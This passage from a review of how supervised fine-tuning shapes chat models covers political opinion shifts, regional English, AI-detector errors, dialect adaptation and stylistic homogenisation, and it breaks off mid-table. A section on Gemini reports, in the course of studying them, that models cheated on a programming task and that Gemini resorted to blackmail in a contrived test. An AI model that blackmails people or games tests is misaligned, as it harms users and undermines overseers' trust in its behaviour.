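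When asked open questions such as "What do you think about Black people?", the version trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did.

The effect was smaller on the OpinionQA survey, where training on right-leaning economics answers reduced GPT-4.1's lean towards Democrats from 0.05 to 0.01, and training on left-leaning ones raised it to 0.07. The shifts were also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of general assistant answers, the left-leaning version kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning version remained significantly different on only two of the ten subjects.

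This is some of the best evidence that a model infers what kind of person wrote its demonstrations. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant without changing their content, the shift became weaker. A writer's tone may therefore affect how far their opinions spread. Perhaps assistant prose reveals less about its author, or perhaps the model has already learned to associate it with neutral answers.

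Models trained on right-leaning answers became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road, and models trained on left-leaning answers became more likely to choose a left turn. Conservatives presumably don't prefer right turns, so this looks like an association between the political and directional meanings of "left" and "right". Some of the political shift could also come from associations between ideas, a simpler process than the model inferring something about a person.

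Graham and colleagues also put five of the training answers in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Its economics answers were then much like the fine-tuned model's, but its answers on other subjects changed much less. Trying a few demonstrations in a prompt may therefore show a developer the direction of a shift before fine-tuning, but not its full size.

A narrow dataset doesn't always move a model's politics in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a researcher trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to support "coastal" sports teams and another to support "southern" ones. The researcher expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative, but the two gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, with no clear lean either way. Very simple statements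 about teams may reveal too little about a supporter's politics, whereas the music answers had suggested a whole personality.

A model that gives neutral answers may still contain partisan associations. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of a base model and its chat version along directions linked to partisan content. The base model's text became partisan on politically charged prompts, while the chat version's stayed balanced. The researchers concluded that training had left the partisan structure intact.

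The numerical evidence for this is weak. The partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, but it was calculated from the alteration itself, so it would have moved equally whatever the chat model had learned. The experiment does show that the chat model could produce balanced text under an alteration that made the base model partisan.

### Gemini after SFT alone

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found in 2026 that SFT can also account for much of a large commercial model's behaviour. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through the original training and fine-tuned them on Gemini's own SFT data. They then compared these models with Google's public versions, which also go through reinforcement learning.

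The two kinds of model refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones and cheated on a programming task at similar rates. They also made similar choices in ethical dilemmas and responded similarly to 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene to change Gemini's behaviour.

The researchers don't extend the claim to other companies' models, and they warn that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Their tests covered safety, not political opinions. Reinforcement learning could also have had an indirect influence, because Gemini's SFT data includes answers by a "teacher" model, and SFT could pass on habits the teacher learned through reinforcement learning.

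### Why deleting examples can fail

A second update from Google DeepMind reports that when SFT causes an unwanted habit, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly badly. The team studied three of Gemini's traits: it sometimes refused to believe that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

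In one experiment, researchers gave the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data to several teacher models, then trained a copy of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each teacher's answers. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers was confused about dates and blackmailed people. The models trained on other teachers' answers largely lacked these traits. Since the prompts and the base model were the same, the difference came from which teacher wrote the answers.

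The team then looked for the examples that caused these behaviors. Dates came up in the answers to 734 of the 10,000 prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from Olmo's data removed the confusion about dates. Deleting those prompts and their answers instead had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play a role, and that the new model learned this general tendency.

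Distress followed a different pattern. It fell when the team changed the prompts, but didn't depend much on which model had answered them.

The researchers considered seven reasons why deletion might fail:

| Possible reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Still possible |
| Answers carry a hidden signal that only a closely related model can pick up | Unlikely, because the teacher and the new model had different starting parameters |
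| The data tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it has read about Gemini | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining answers still suggest an assistant that has the trait | Mild support, because the traits grew gradually as the team added more of Gemini's answers |
| The data doesn't show what to do in the test situation, so the model falls back on its original training | Possible for distress |
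| Some prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Possible for distress, but not the main cause of the other two |
| The original training fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

The team calls these results preliminary, and still doesn't know which features of the remaining answers carry the traits.

If human demonstrations work the same way, deleting a writer's most partisan answers might not remove that writer's politics from the model. Replacing them with someone else's answers to the same prompts might work better, because the model would then have an example of what to do instead. Nobody appears to have tested this with human writers, whose answers are likely to be less consistent than a single teacher model's.

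## Regional English and favoured words

A writer's English should be easier to trace to a country than their politics. Educated liberals live in many countries, but some spellings and phrases are much more common in one country than in others. If demonstrators pass on these habits, a chat model might write a little like people in the places where its developer hired demonstrators. The best-known claim of this kind is that ChatGPT overuses the word "delve" because Nigerians helped to train it.

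### The "delve" hypothesis

The claim comes from a Guardian column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Hern, 2024). A few weeks earlier, Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne University of Technology had pointed out how often ChatGPT wrote "delve". About half a percent of the articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, contained the word, 10 to 100 times the share of a few years before.

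Hern's explanation was that AI companies hire workers in countries where English speakers are cheap to employ, and that these workers write examples in the English they know. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that the model learned from the workers' examples to write "slightly like an African".

Hern gave no figures for Nigerian business English and no evidence that Nigerians had worked on ChatGPT. The only worker he named was a content moderator in Kenya. None of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality was Nigerian, though OpenAI may have hired different people for ChatGPT.

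The column describes workers who write examples, so its claim is partly about demonstrations. In a note on the column under the same title, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Willison called it "a pretty solid theory" but described workers who vote on the best answer. Writing examples and voting on answers influence the model in different ways, and someone who never writes "delve" might still prefer an answer that contains it.

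In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, the linguists Juzek and Ward (2024) soon checked the claim about vocabulary. They searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many English-speaking countries, for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, and found no sign that any country's English used them especially often. This counts against Hern's explanation, but not decisively, because most countries have only about a million words in the collection, which is very little for studying a rare word, and the texts aren't specifically business English.

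### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to trace a model's English to the workers who helped train it. In March 2024, the data supplier Scale AI cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan from Remotasks, its platform for online work. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months before the cutoff and released Llama 3.1 four months after it. Chooi reasoned that Nigerians had probably helped to train Llama 2's chat model but not Llama 3.1's.

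The comparison had four steps:

1. Chooi gave the same prompts to the base and chat versions of both models. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two standard sets of requests for testing chat models.
2. The answers were split into bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. "It is not a problem" contains "it is", "is not", "not a" and "a problem".
3. Chooi compared how often each pair occurred in the models' answers, in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and in a much larger sample of American English. As in GlobalOpinionQA, the measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance. Here it is 0 if two texts use every pair equally often and 1 if they have no pairs in common.
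4. For each model, Chooi subtracted the distance to the Nigerian texts from the distance to the American ones. A larger result means that the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. Chooi then checked how this gap changed between the base and chat versions, and compared the change in Llama 2 with the change in Llama 3.1.

The last step, a "difference in differences", is meant to remove anything that affects both models equally, such as a general effect of learning to answer questions.

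| Model | Distance to Nigerian texts | Distance to American texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The gap is the same in both base models. It grew by 0.0033 in Llama 2's chat version and shrank by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1's, a difference of 0.0049. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moved away from it.

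Both chat models ended up further from the Nigerian and the American texts than their base models were. Llama 2 moved 0.0033 away from the Nigerian texts and 0.0066 away from the American ones, so it moved toward the Nigerian texts only relative to the American ones.

Chooi also looked for the word pairs that contributed most to the pattern. "It is" and "is not" were among the pairs typical of both the Nigerian texts and Llama 2's chat model, while "it's a" and "it's not" were among those typical of both the American texts and Llama 3.1's chat model. The uncontracted forms fit earlier descriptions of Nigerian English, in which formal language is a sign of education and many people learn English at school rather than at home.

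### Other reasons the two models might differ

Meta's use of Nigerian workers is an assumption. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta hired Scale AI, and notes that Meta later bought 49% of the company. But that deal came almost two years after Llama 2's release. Even if Meta did use Remotasks, nobody outside the companies knows how many of the workers were Nigerian.

The Nigerian and American texts also differ in more than nationality. All four models are closer to the Nigerian texts, even the base models, which learned mainly from American English on the web. A measure of regional English alone should have put the base models closer to the American texts. The American list includes "I was", "and then" and "like a", which are common in stories and conversation anywhere. If the American sample contains more storytelling, a chat model that learns to write like an essayist will seem to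 become more Nigerian. Chooi acknowledges this problem and could not find Nigerian and American collections with matching subjects.

The base models' answers are also an uncertain starting point. When asked about actors who began on Broadway, Llama 3.1's base model wrote a paragraph about Broadway being a street in New York and then repeated it word for word. Such repetition affects the word counts for reasons unrelated to regional English.

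The result is also small, a difference of 0.0049. By comparison, the Nigerian and American texts are 0.6617 apart, and the two chat models are 0.6011 apart. The table of distances has no margins of error, so it is hard to say whether different prompts would give the same result.

Avoiding contractions is the clearest sign of a Nigerian influence, but a developer could produce the same pattern by instructing its writers. OpenAI's researchers asked the writer they hired for the PALMS study for answers without contractions. Chooi argues that a general push toward formality would have removed contractions from both Llama models. That is reasonable, but Meta may have wanted a formal assistant in 2023 and a more conversational one in 2024. Young Nigerians don't necessarily avoid contractions either. In a survey Chooi cites, 87% of students at a Nigerian college used them in their writing.

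The Llama 2 model was also larger, with 13 billion parameters to the Llama 3.1 model's 8 billion, and Meta probably used different SFT data for each. Both chat models also had preference training, so if Nigerian workers did influence Llama 2, the comparison can't show whether they did it by writing answers or by judging them.

The evidence on "delve" itself is weaker still:

| Text | Word pairs with "delve" | All word pairs | Rate per million |
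|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian texts | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| American texts | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

The Nigerian rate is four times the American one, as Hern's claim would predict, but the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs. Each use of a word normally appears in two pairs, so those five may represent only about three uses. Llama 3.1's chat model, which supposedly had no Nigerian workers, used "delve" more often than Llama 2's. Chooi notes that the rate rose eightfold from base to chat model in Llama 2 and only sixfold in Llama 3.1, but one more occurrence in Llama 2's base text would have reduced its increase to fourfold. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion about "delve".

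Training the same base model with different groups of workers would be a stronger test, but Chooi suggests a less expensive one. Remotasks shut out Kenyans but not Filipinos, so if workers' English shapes the model's, Llama 3.1 should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English.

### Do people prefer the words that models overuse?

Chat models clearly overuse certain words, even if nobody can trace "delve" to Nigeria. Juzek and Ward identified 21 of these words by comparing abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in a collection of 26.7 million from PubMed. They kept words that had become much more common without an obvious reason, which excluded terms like "omicron". They then had GPT-3.5 write roughly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept only the words it used significantly more often than the human authors had.

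These are the rates per million words for three of the 21:

| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |

The favoured words changed a lot between two OpenAI models. "Delves" became much rarer in GPT-4o mini, and "underscores" became 17 times as common. OpenAI may have acted to reduce "delve" after the word drew publicity, or raters may have grown tired of it. Either way, a stable regional vocabulary among the workers would not explain the change by itself.

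The favoured words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific papers than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, so the model probably didn't just copy their frequency from the web. Later training is a more likely source. GPT-3.5's abstracts were more predictable than human ones to Llama 2's chat version, but slightly less predictable to its base version. This comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

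Juzek and Ward suspected that models favour certain words because of the people who judge their answers. They asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one without. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). The raters liked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence significantly less. They may already have learned to associate the word with chatbots. Forcing GPT-3.5 to include particular words may also have made its abstracts worse.

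Their second study corrected some of these problems. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), they had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts from the halfway point. The chat version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

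The researchers then had the chat version write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the model's favoured words and one that had few. This time they recruited 400 people, about 90% of them from Africa, from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire there. Nearly half failed the checks for attention and speed, which left 4,039 ratings. The raters chose the version with more favoured words 52.4% of the time.

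Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and it gives the same estimate, 52.4%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is about 1.5 standard errors from an even split (p ≈ 0.13). Juzek and Ward call this estimate significant too, but the test they cite compares it with zero, not 50%.

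A preference of this size could still matter if it is real, because preference training adds up small differences over many judgements. But the study doesn't support the "delve" hypothesis. The researchers had removed every abstract containing "delve" or the other 20 words, to avoid a backlash against them. They also had no British or American raters for comparison, so the preference may not be regional. They suggest that the raters' youth or dialect may explain it, or that raters may skim unfamiliar text and treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which fits the age explanation.

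The study also provides little evidence about demonstrations. Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between Llama's base and chat versions mainly to preference training, reasoning that SFT isn't known to cause overuse of words. Later evidence makes that assumption doubtful. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from open models after each stage of training. The share of Olmo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the most popular answer among 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with SFT, then changed little with preference training. Some of the increase came from the model learning to answer at all, and one-word answers may not behave like vocabulary in longer prose, but SFT can't be ruled out as a source of favoured words.

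### Writers whom people mistake for chatbots

Hern predicted that if chatbots sound African, people will accuse Africans of sounding like chatbots. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang describes this experience in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT* (Olang). He says that his balanced sentences and careful transitions come from the formal English he learned at school, and that ChatGPT writes like him and millions of others with the same education. This resemblance could arise even if no Kenyan trained the model, because formal prose is common on the web and a developer anywhere might ask for it.

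Because of this resemblance, software that claims to detect AI writing can lead to false accusations. The best-known study of the problem, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), tested seven detectors on 91 human essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 by American eighth-grade pupils. Liang (2025) gives the detailed figures in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays but made almost no mistakes on the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

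Chooi suggests that detectors might make such mistakes because chat models have picked up the English of their workers. The 2023 study suggests instead that the cause was a limited vocabulary, which is almost the opposite of a fondness for "delve" and "intricate". The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese forum, and the ones that every detector flagged had unusually predictable wording. The detectors flagged fewer of them after the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary more like a native speaker's, and flagged more of the American essays after the researchers asked it to simplify those.

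Error rates also depend heavily on the detector. Turnitin, which sells one, said it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments.

In the largest recent test, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026, *Style as a Confound*) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 pairs of texts, each an academic manuscript by a non-native speaker and a version corrected by professional editors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, one detector flagged 0.0% as AI-written and another flagged 100%. Editing raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered the share flagged by MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%. Some detectors are clearly useless for this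 purpose and others rarely flag human writing by mistake, so a single error rate for "AI detectors" has little meaning.

None of these studies tested Nigerian or Kenyan English specifically. Bendo (2026), in *False Positives in AI Writing Detection*, tested two detectors on ten essays by Filipino students, which is too few to establish an error rate.

Days after the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, The Atlantic reported that Pangram, a leading AI detector, had flagged almost all of his story. He denied using AI. The organisers spent a month examining his drafts and their timestamps, found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and upheld the award, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). NPR also notes that all the writers accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite.

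The case doesn't fit a simple theory that detectors mistake African English for AI, because Pangram rated the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human, according to The Atlantic. MyJoyOnline's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* describes another dispute, in which a Canadian-Haitian novelist withdrew from the Prix Goncourt. The English of Nigerian workers can't explain that accusation, since the prize is for books in French. Bias may instead affect whose work people decide to check.

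### Training models to answer in the user's English

Developers could try to make a model adapt its English to each user, but it isn't obvious that users want this. Many people say "I am, like, really tired" but don't want an assistant to write it. For *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of several kinds of English, including Nigerian and Philippine, reviewed lists of grammatical features from their own dialects and said that a chatbot should avoid up to 90% of them, depending on the dialect.

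Oh and colleagues made two sets of rules, one for how users write and one for how a model should reply. In a separate test, speakers of six dialects preferred replies that followed the rules for models in 81% of comparisons and replies that imitated users in 4%. The preferred replies still used local words and spellings, such as "hot press", the Irish term for a linen closet.

Current training mostly removes regional and informal English from models' replies. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten open models through each stage of training. They wrote the same requests in standard American English and in six other varieties, then measured how much the replies changed. Their score is 1 if two replies differ as much as the requests did, and 0 if they don't differ at all. In Olmo 2 7B, the score for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120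 after SFT and 0.058 after preference training. For African American English, it was 0.022 in the base model and almost zero after SFT.

The models could still write in these varieties. When Kou and colleagues asked Olmo 2 7B to use African American English, the model used its features at 57% of the rate in authentic texts, compared with 1% when they didn't ask. Five commercial chatbots also partly answered in Nigerian Pidgin when users wrote in it, with scores between 0.116 and 0.502. Nigerian Pidgin is very different from the formal Nigerian English in Hern's column, so the Pidgin answers aren't evidence that Nigerian workers shaped the chatbots.

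Oh and colleagues tried to teach regional English to Qwen3 8B, a small open model, through SFT. They trained it on conversations in nine kinds of English to choose the reply that suited the user's dialect. On short conversations, its accuracy rose from about 30% to about 90%, higher than that of much larger models, though choosing a suitable reply from a list is easier than writing one. Its accuracy at identifying the dialect of real texts also rose, from 38.9% to 58.3%.

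Kou and colleagues used preference training to change what a model writes. They took one of the model's own replies and made a version that matched the user's dialect and an exaggerated version full of dialect features. They then trained the model on three kinds of comparison:

- For a dialect speaker, the matching version is better than the standard one.
- For a dialect speaker, the matching version is better than the exaggerated one.
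- For a user who writes standard English, the standard version is better than the exaggerated one.

In Olmo 2 1B, this raised the score from 0.002 to 0.176 on dialect features that the training had left out. Replies to users of standard English showed no detectable increase in dialect. Training with only the first kind of comparison made the model exaggerate. Its Singaporean replies had 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the users' requests did, and it put dialect into replies to other users too.

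The full method still met only two of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. The model sometimes used dialect even when users asked for standard English, and the gain in Qwen3 8B was just 0.017. The researchers also trained one model on the matching replies as ordinary demonstrations, without comparisons, and its replies moved no closer to the user's English.

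## Why fine-tuned models write alike

Besides removing regional English, fine-tuning tends to make chat models repeat themselves and sound like one another. This loss of variety in wording, form or viewpoint is called homogenisation, and researchers measure it at three levels.

| Level | What researchers compare | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | Repeated answers to the same prompt | Average similarity between pairs of answers |
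| One model, many prompts | Answers on different subjects | How much style varies across the answers, or how often phrases recur |
| Several models, one prompt | Different models' answers | Average similarity between pairs from different models |

To compare meanings, researchers usually turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

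$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Researchers can compare the meaning of two texts by converting each into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity between the lists. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. To compare wording, researchers can count shared words and short phrases, as in Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as answers overlap more.

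These measures can give conflicting results. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts earlier studies by the kind of variety they measured. In some of these studies, fine-tuning increased the variety of vocabulary but reduced the variety of sentence structure and meaning. In another, answers became more alike, but each one covered more viewpoints, so each user may see more opinions than before even though all users see much the same ones.

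### Chat models compared with human writers

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the real second passage. They counted 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. These are some of the rates for GPT-4o:

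| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she closed the door" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he left early surprised us" | 2.6 times |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Passive with no agent | "The window was broken" | About half |

The base versions of Llama 3 used most stylistic features at close to human rates, while the chat versions had the same dense, noun-heavy style as GPT-4o. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, although the prompts covered many genres. Like other comparisons of base and chat models, this one can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

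Chat models still differed from one another in style. Using only the 66 features, a classifier picked the right source out of seven (people and the six models) for 66% of passages, compared with 14% by guessing. Most of its mistakes came from confusing two sizes of the same model. GPT-4o rarely joined clauses with words like "and", while every version of Llama did so more than people do.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with 16 models, in English and Czech. They combined the features into broader dimensions, such as how conversational or informational a text is. On each dimension, they averaged the difference between the model's continuation and the human one. They divided this average by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts, because people's style also changes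 within a text.

In English, most models wrote continuations that were more informational, less reliant on context and less abstract than the originals. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best, with a shift about as large as the one between two halves of a human text, and davinci-002, an older base model, also did well. Storytelling features, however, hardly shifted in most models, and GPT-3.5 in a mode that simply continues text was good at temperature 1 but second worst at temperature 0. In Czech, the best model did about as badly as the worst models in English.

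These scores measure how far a model's average style moves, not how much variety it loses, so a model that wrote every text in exactly the average human style would get a perfect score. But Milička and colleagues' plots of individual texts show some loss of variety. Many very different texts from the chat version of Llama 3.1 fall at almost the same point on two dimensions.

The gap in variety between human and model writing doesn't seem to be shrinking. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that chat models from 2025 wrote news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models did, while the variety of human news writing stayed the same.

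### Stories after each stage of training

In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues had four versions of Olmo 32B finish short stories that had been cut off partway. The versions were the base model and the models after SFT, preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 by writers in guided workshops and 100 from a public website. The table shows results for the *New Yorker* stories.

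| Measure | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes between sentences | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 after both |
| Variance of style across stories, relative to human | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49, then 0.52 |
| Variance among repeated endings to one story, relative to base | n/a | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 to 0.43 |

SFT removed most of the base model's variety across stories, but some of that loss was probably an improvement, because the base model had been six times as varied as the human authors. SFT had much less effect on the variety among endings the model wrote for the same story. Most of that variety was lost later, which suggests that SFT mainly gave the model a consistent style and preference training then made it repeat itself.

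The comparison between the base model and SFT isn't fully controlled, because the base model was given only the text to continue, while the other models were also instructed to continue it. Li and colleagues also can't tell which training examples caused the changes.

Training took the model's endings from more emotional than the human ones to less emotional. Sentences expressing conflict fell from 47% in the base model's endings to 7.5% after all the training, compared with about 20% in the human endings. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human endings.

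The style of the endings also depended less on the story the model was finishing. *New Yorker* stories differ clearly in style from the other two collections, by up to 0.61 on the researchers' measure. After all the training, the model's endings for any two collections differed by at most 0.01, so a reader could barely have told from the style whether the model was finishing a story by a professional or an amateur.

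### Em dashes

Many people treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted them in essays by 12 chat models and in eight published essays by people. The human essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | When told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
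| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Markdown, a simple way to mark headings, lists and bold text, is common on websites for programmers. Freeburg argues that models learn from Markdown to use dashes as boundaries between ideas, and that later training strengthens or weakens the habit. Freeburg concedes that this is hard to test, because the theory can explain high and low rates of dash use equally well.

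The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the chat version used none. Headings, bullet points and other Markdown features also fell, from 28 to 5. Fine-tuning can therefore suppress a habit as well as amplify one. But the base model's rate comes from only four dashes in 8,186 words. If training had made no difference and each dash were independent, all four would land in the base model's half of the text about 5% of the time. The chat version also used no em dashes in the roughly 20,000 words it wrote for the main test, which strengthens the evidence.

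Freeburg attributes the differences between companies mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the tests compared finished chat models, so a developer's demonstrations could be just as responsible.

### Do rival models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests from real users, such as for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers per request from each, and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models' answers, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto.

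Answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they would be similar even if they contained different ideas. This explains some of the gap between a similarity of 0.8 and the 0.1 to 0.2 found for random pairs of answers to different requests. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs only as a guide to the scale.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the same models' answers. They found that pairs of answers with different ideas to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. So the models repeat ideas, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

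The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, 90.2% of the original answers they could examine compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of the answers in a new test of 15 models. These answers are very repetitive, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so today if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the "human" answers.

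Models can share ideas and still have recognisable styles. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, but each model's reviews formed a separate cluster.

The clearest evidence of a common source comes from fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", turned up in 88.3% of 20,000 stories generated with four current models. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text used for original training, but they appear in a set of preference data that all current models have probably used. Lighthouse stories are uncommon even in that set, so a small part of one dataset may have given models from rival companies the same characters.

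### What models remove when they rewrite

People's writing can also become more alike when they ask a model to improve it. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five small open models edit emails, news and social media posts. They tracked 108 expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, such as the Indian English "do the needful" (do what is necessary).

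When told to make the text more professional and grammatical, the models removed 53.1% of these expressions:

| Type of expression | Example of a change | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" to "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" to "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" to "Respond" | 37.1% |

Navneet and colleagues' headline figure is much lower, at 10.26%, but it is an average per text. Most texts probably contributed zero, because the researchers found only 624 of the expressions in 1,490 texts. The 53.1% is a better guide to what happens to an expression when someone uses one.

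Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29%. Sometimes a model kept a word but not its function, for example by leaving "kindly" in a sentence that no longer sounded deferential.

The study had no human editors for comparison, and a human editor told to make an email more professional might also change "Respected sir". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares models with people. When people revised essays, they usually changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, and by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits. The models' versions were less personal and more formal.

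### How much comes from SFT

Early studies attributed much of the similarity to the training that follows SFT. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety compared with SFT, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning reduced variety in small Pythia models.

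*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of Olmo 3 7B's answers at each stage of training, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. Olmo's developers made two main versions, Think and Instruct. The SFT data for Think, which reasons before answering, came from two teacher models. For Instruct, they continued from Think's SFT version with data from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. The table shows changes in semantic variety as a percentage of the base model's.

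| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
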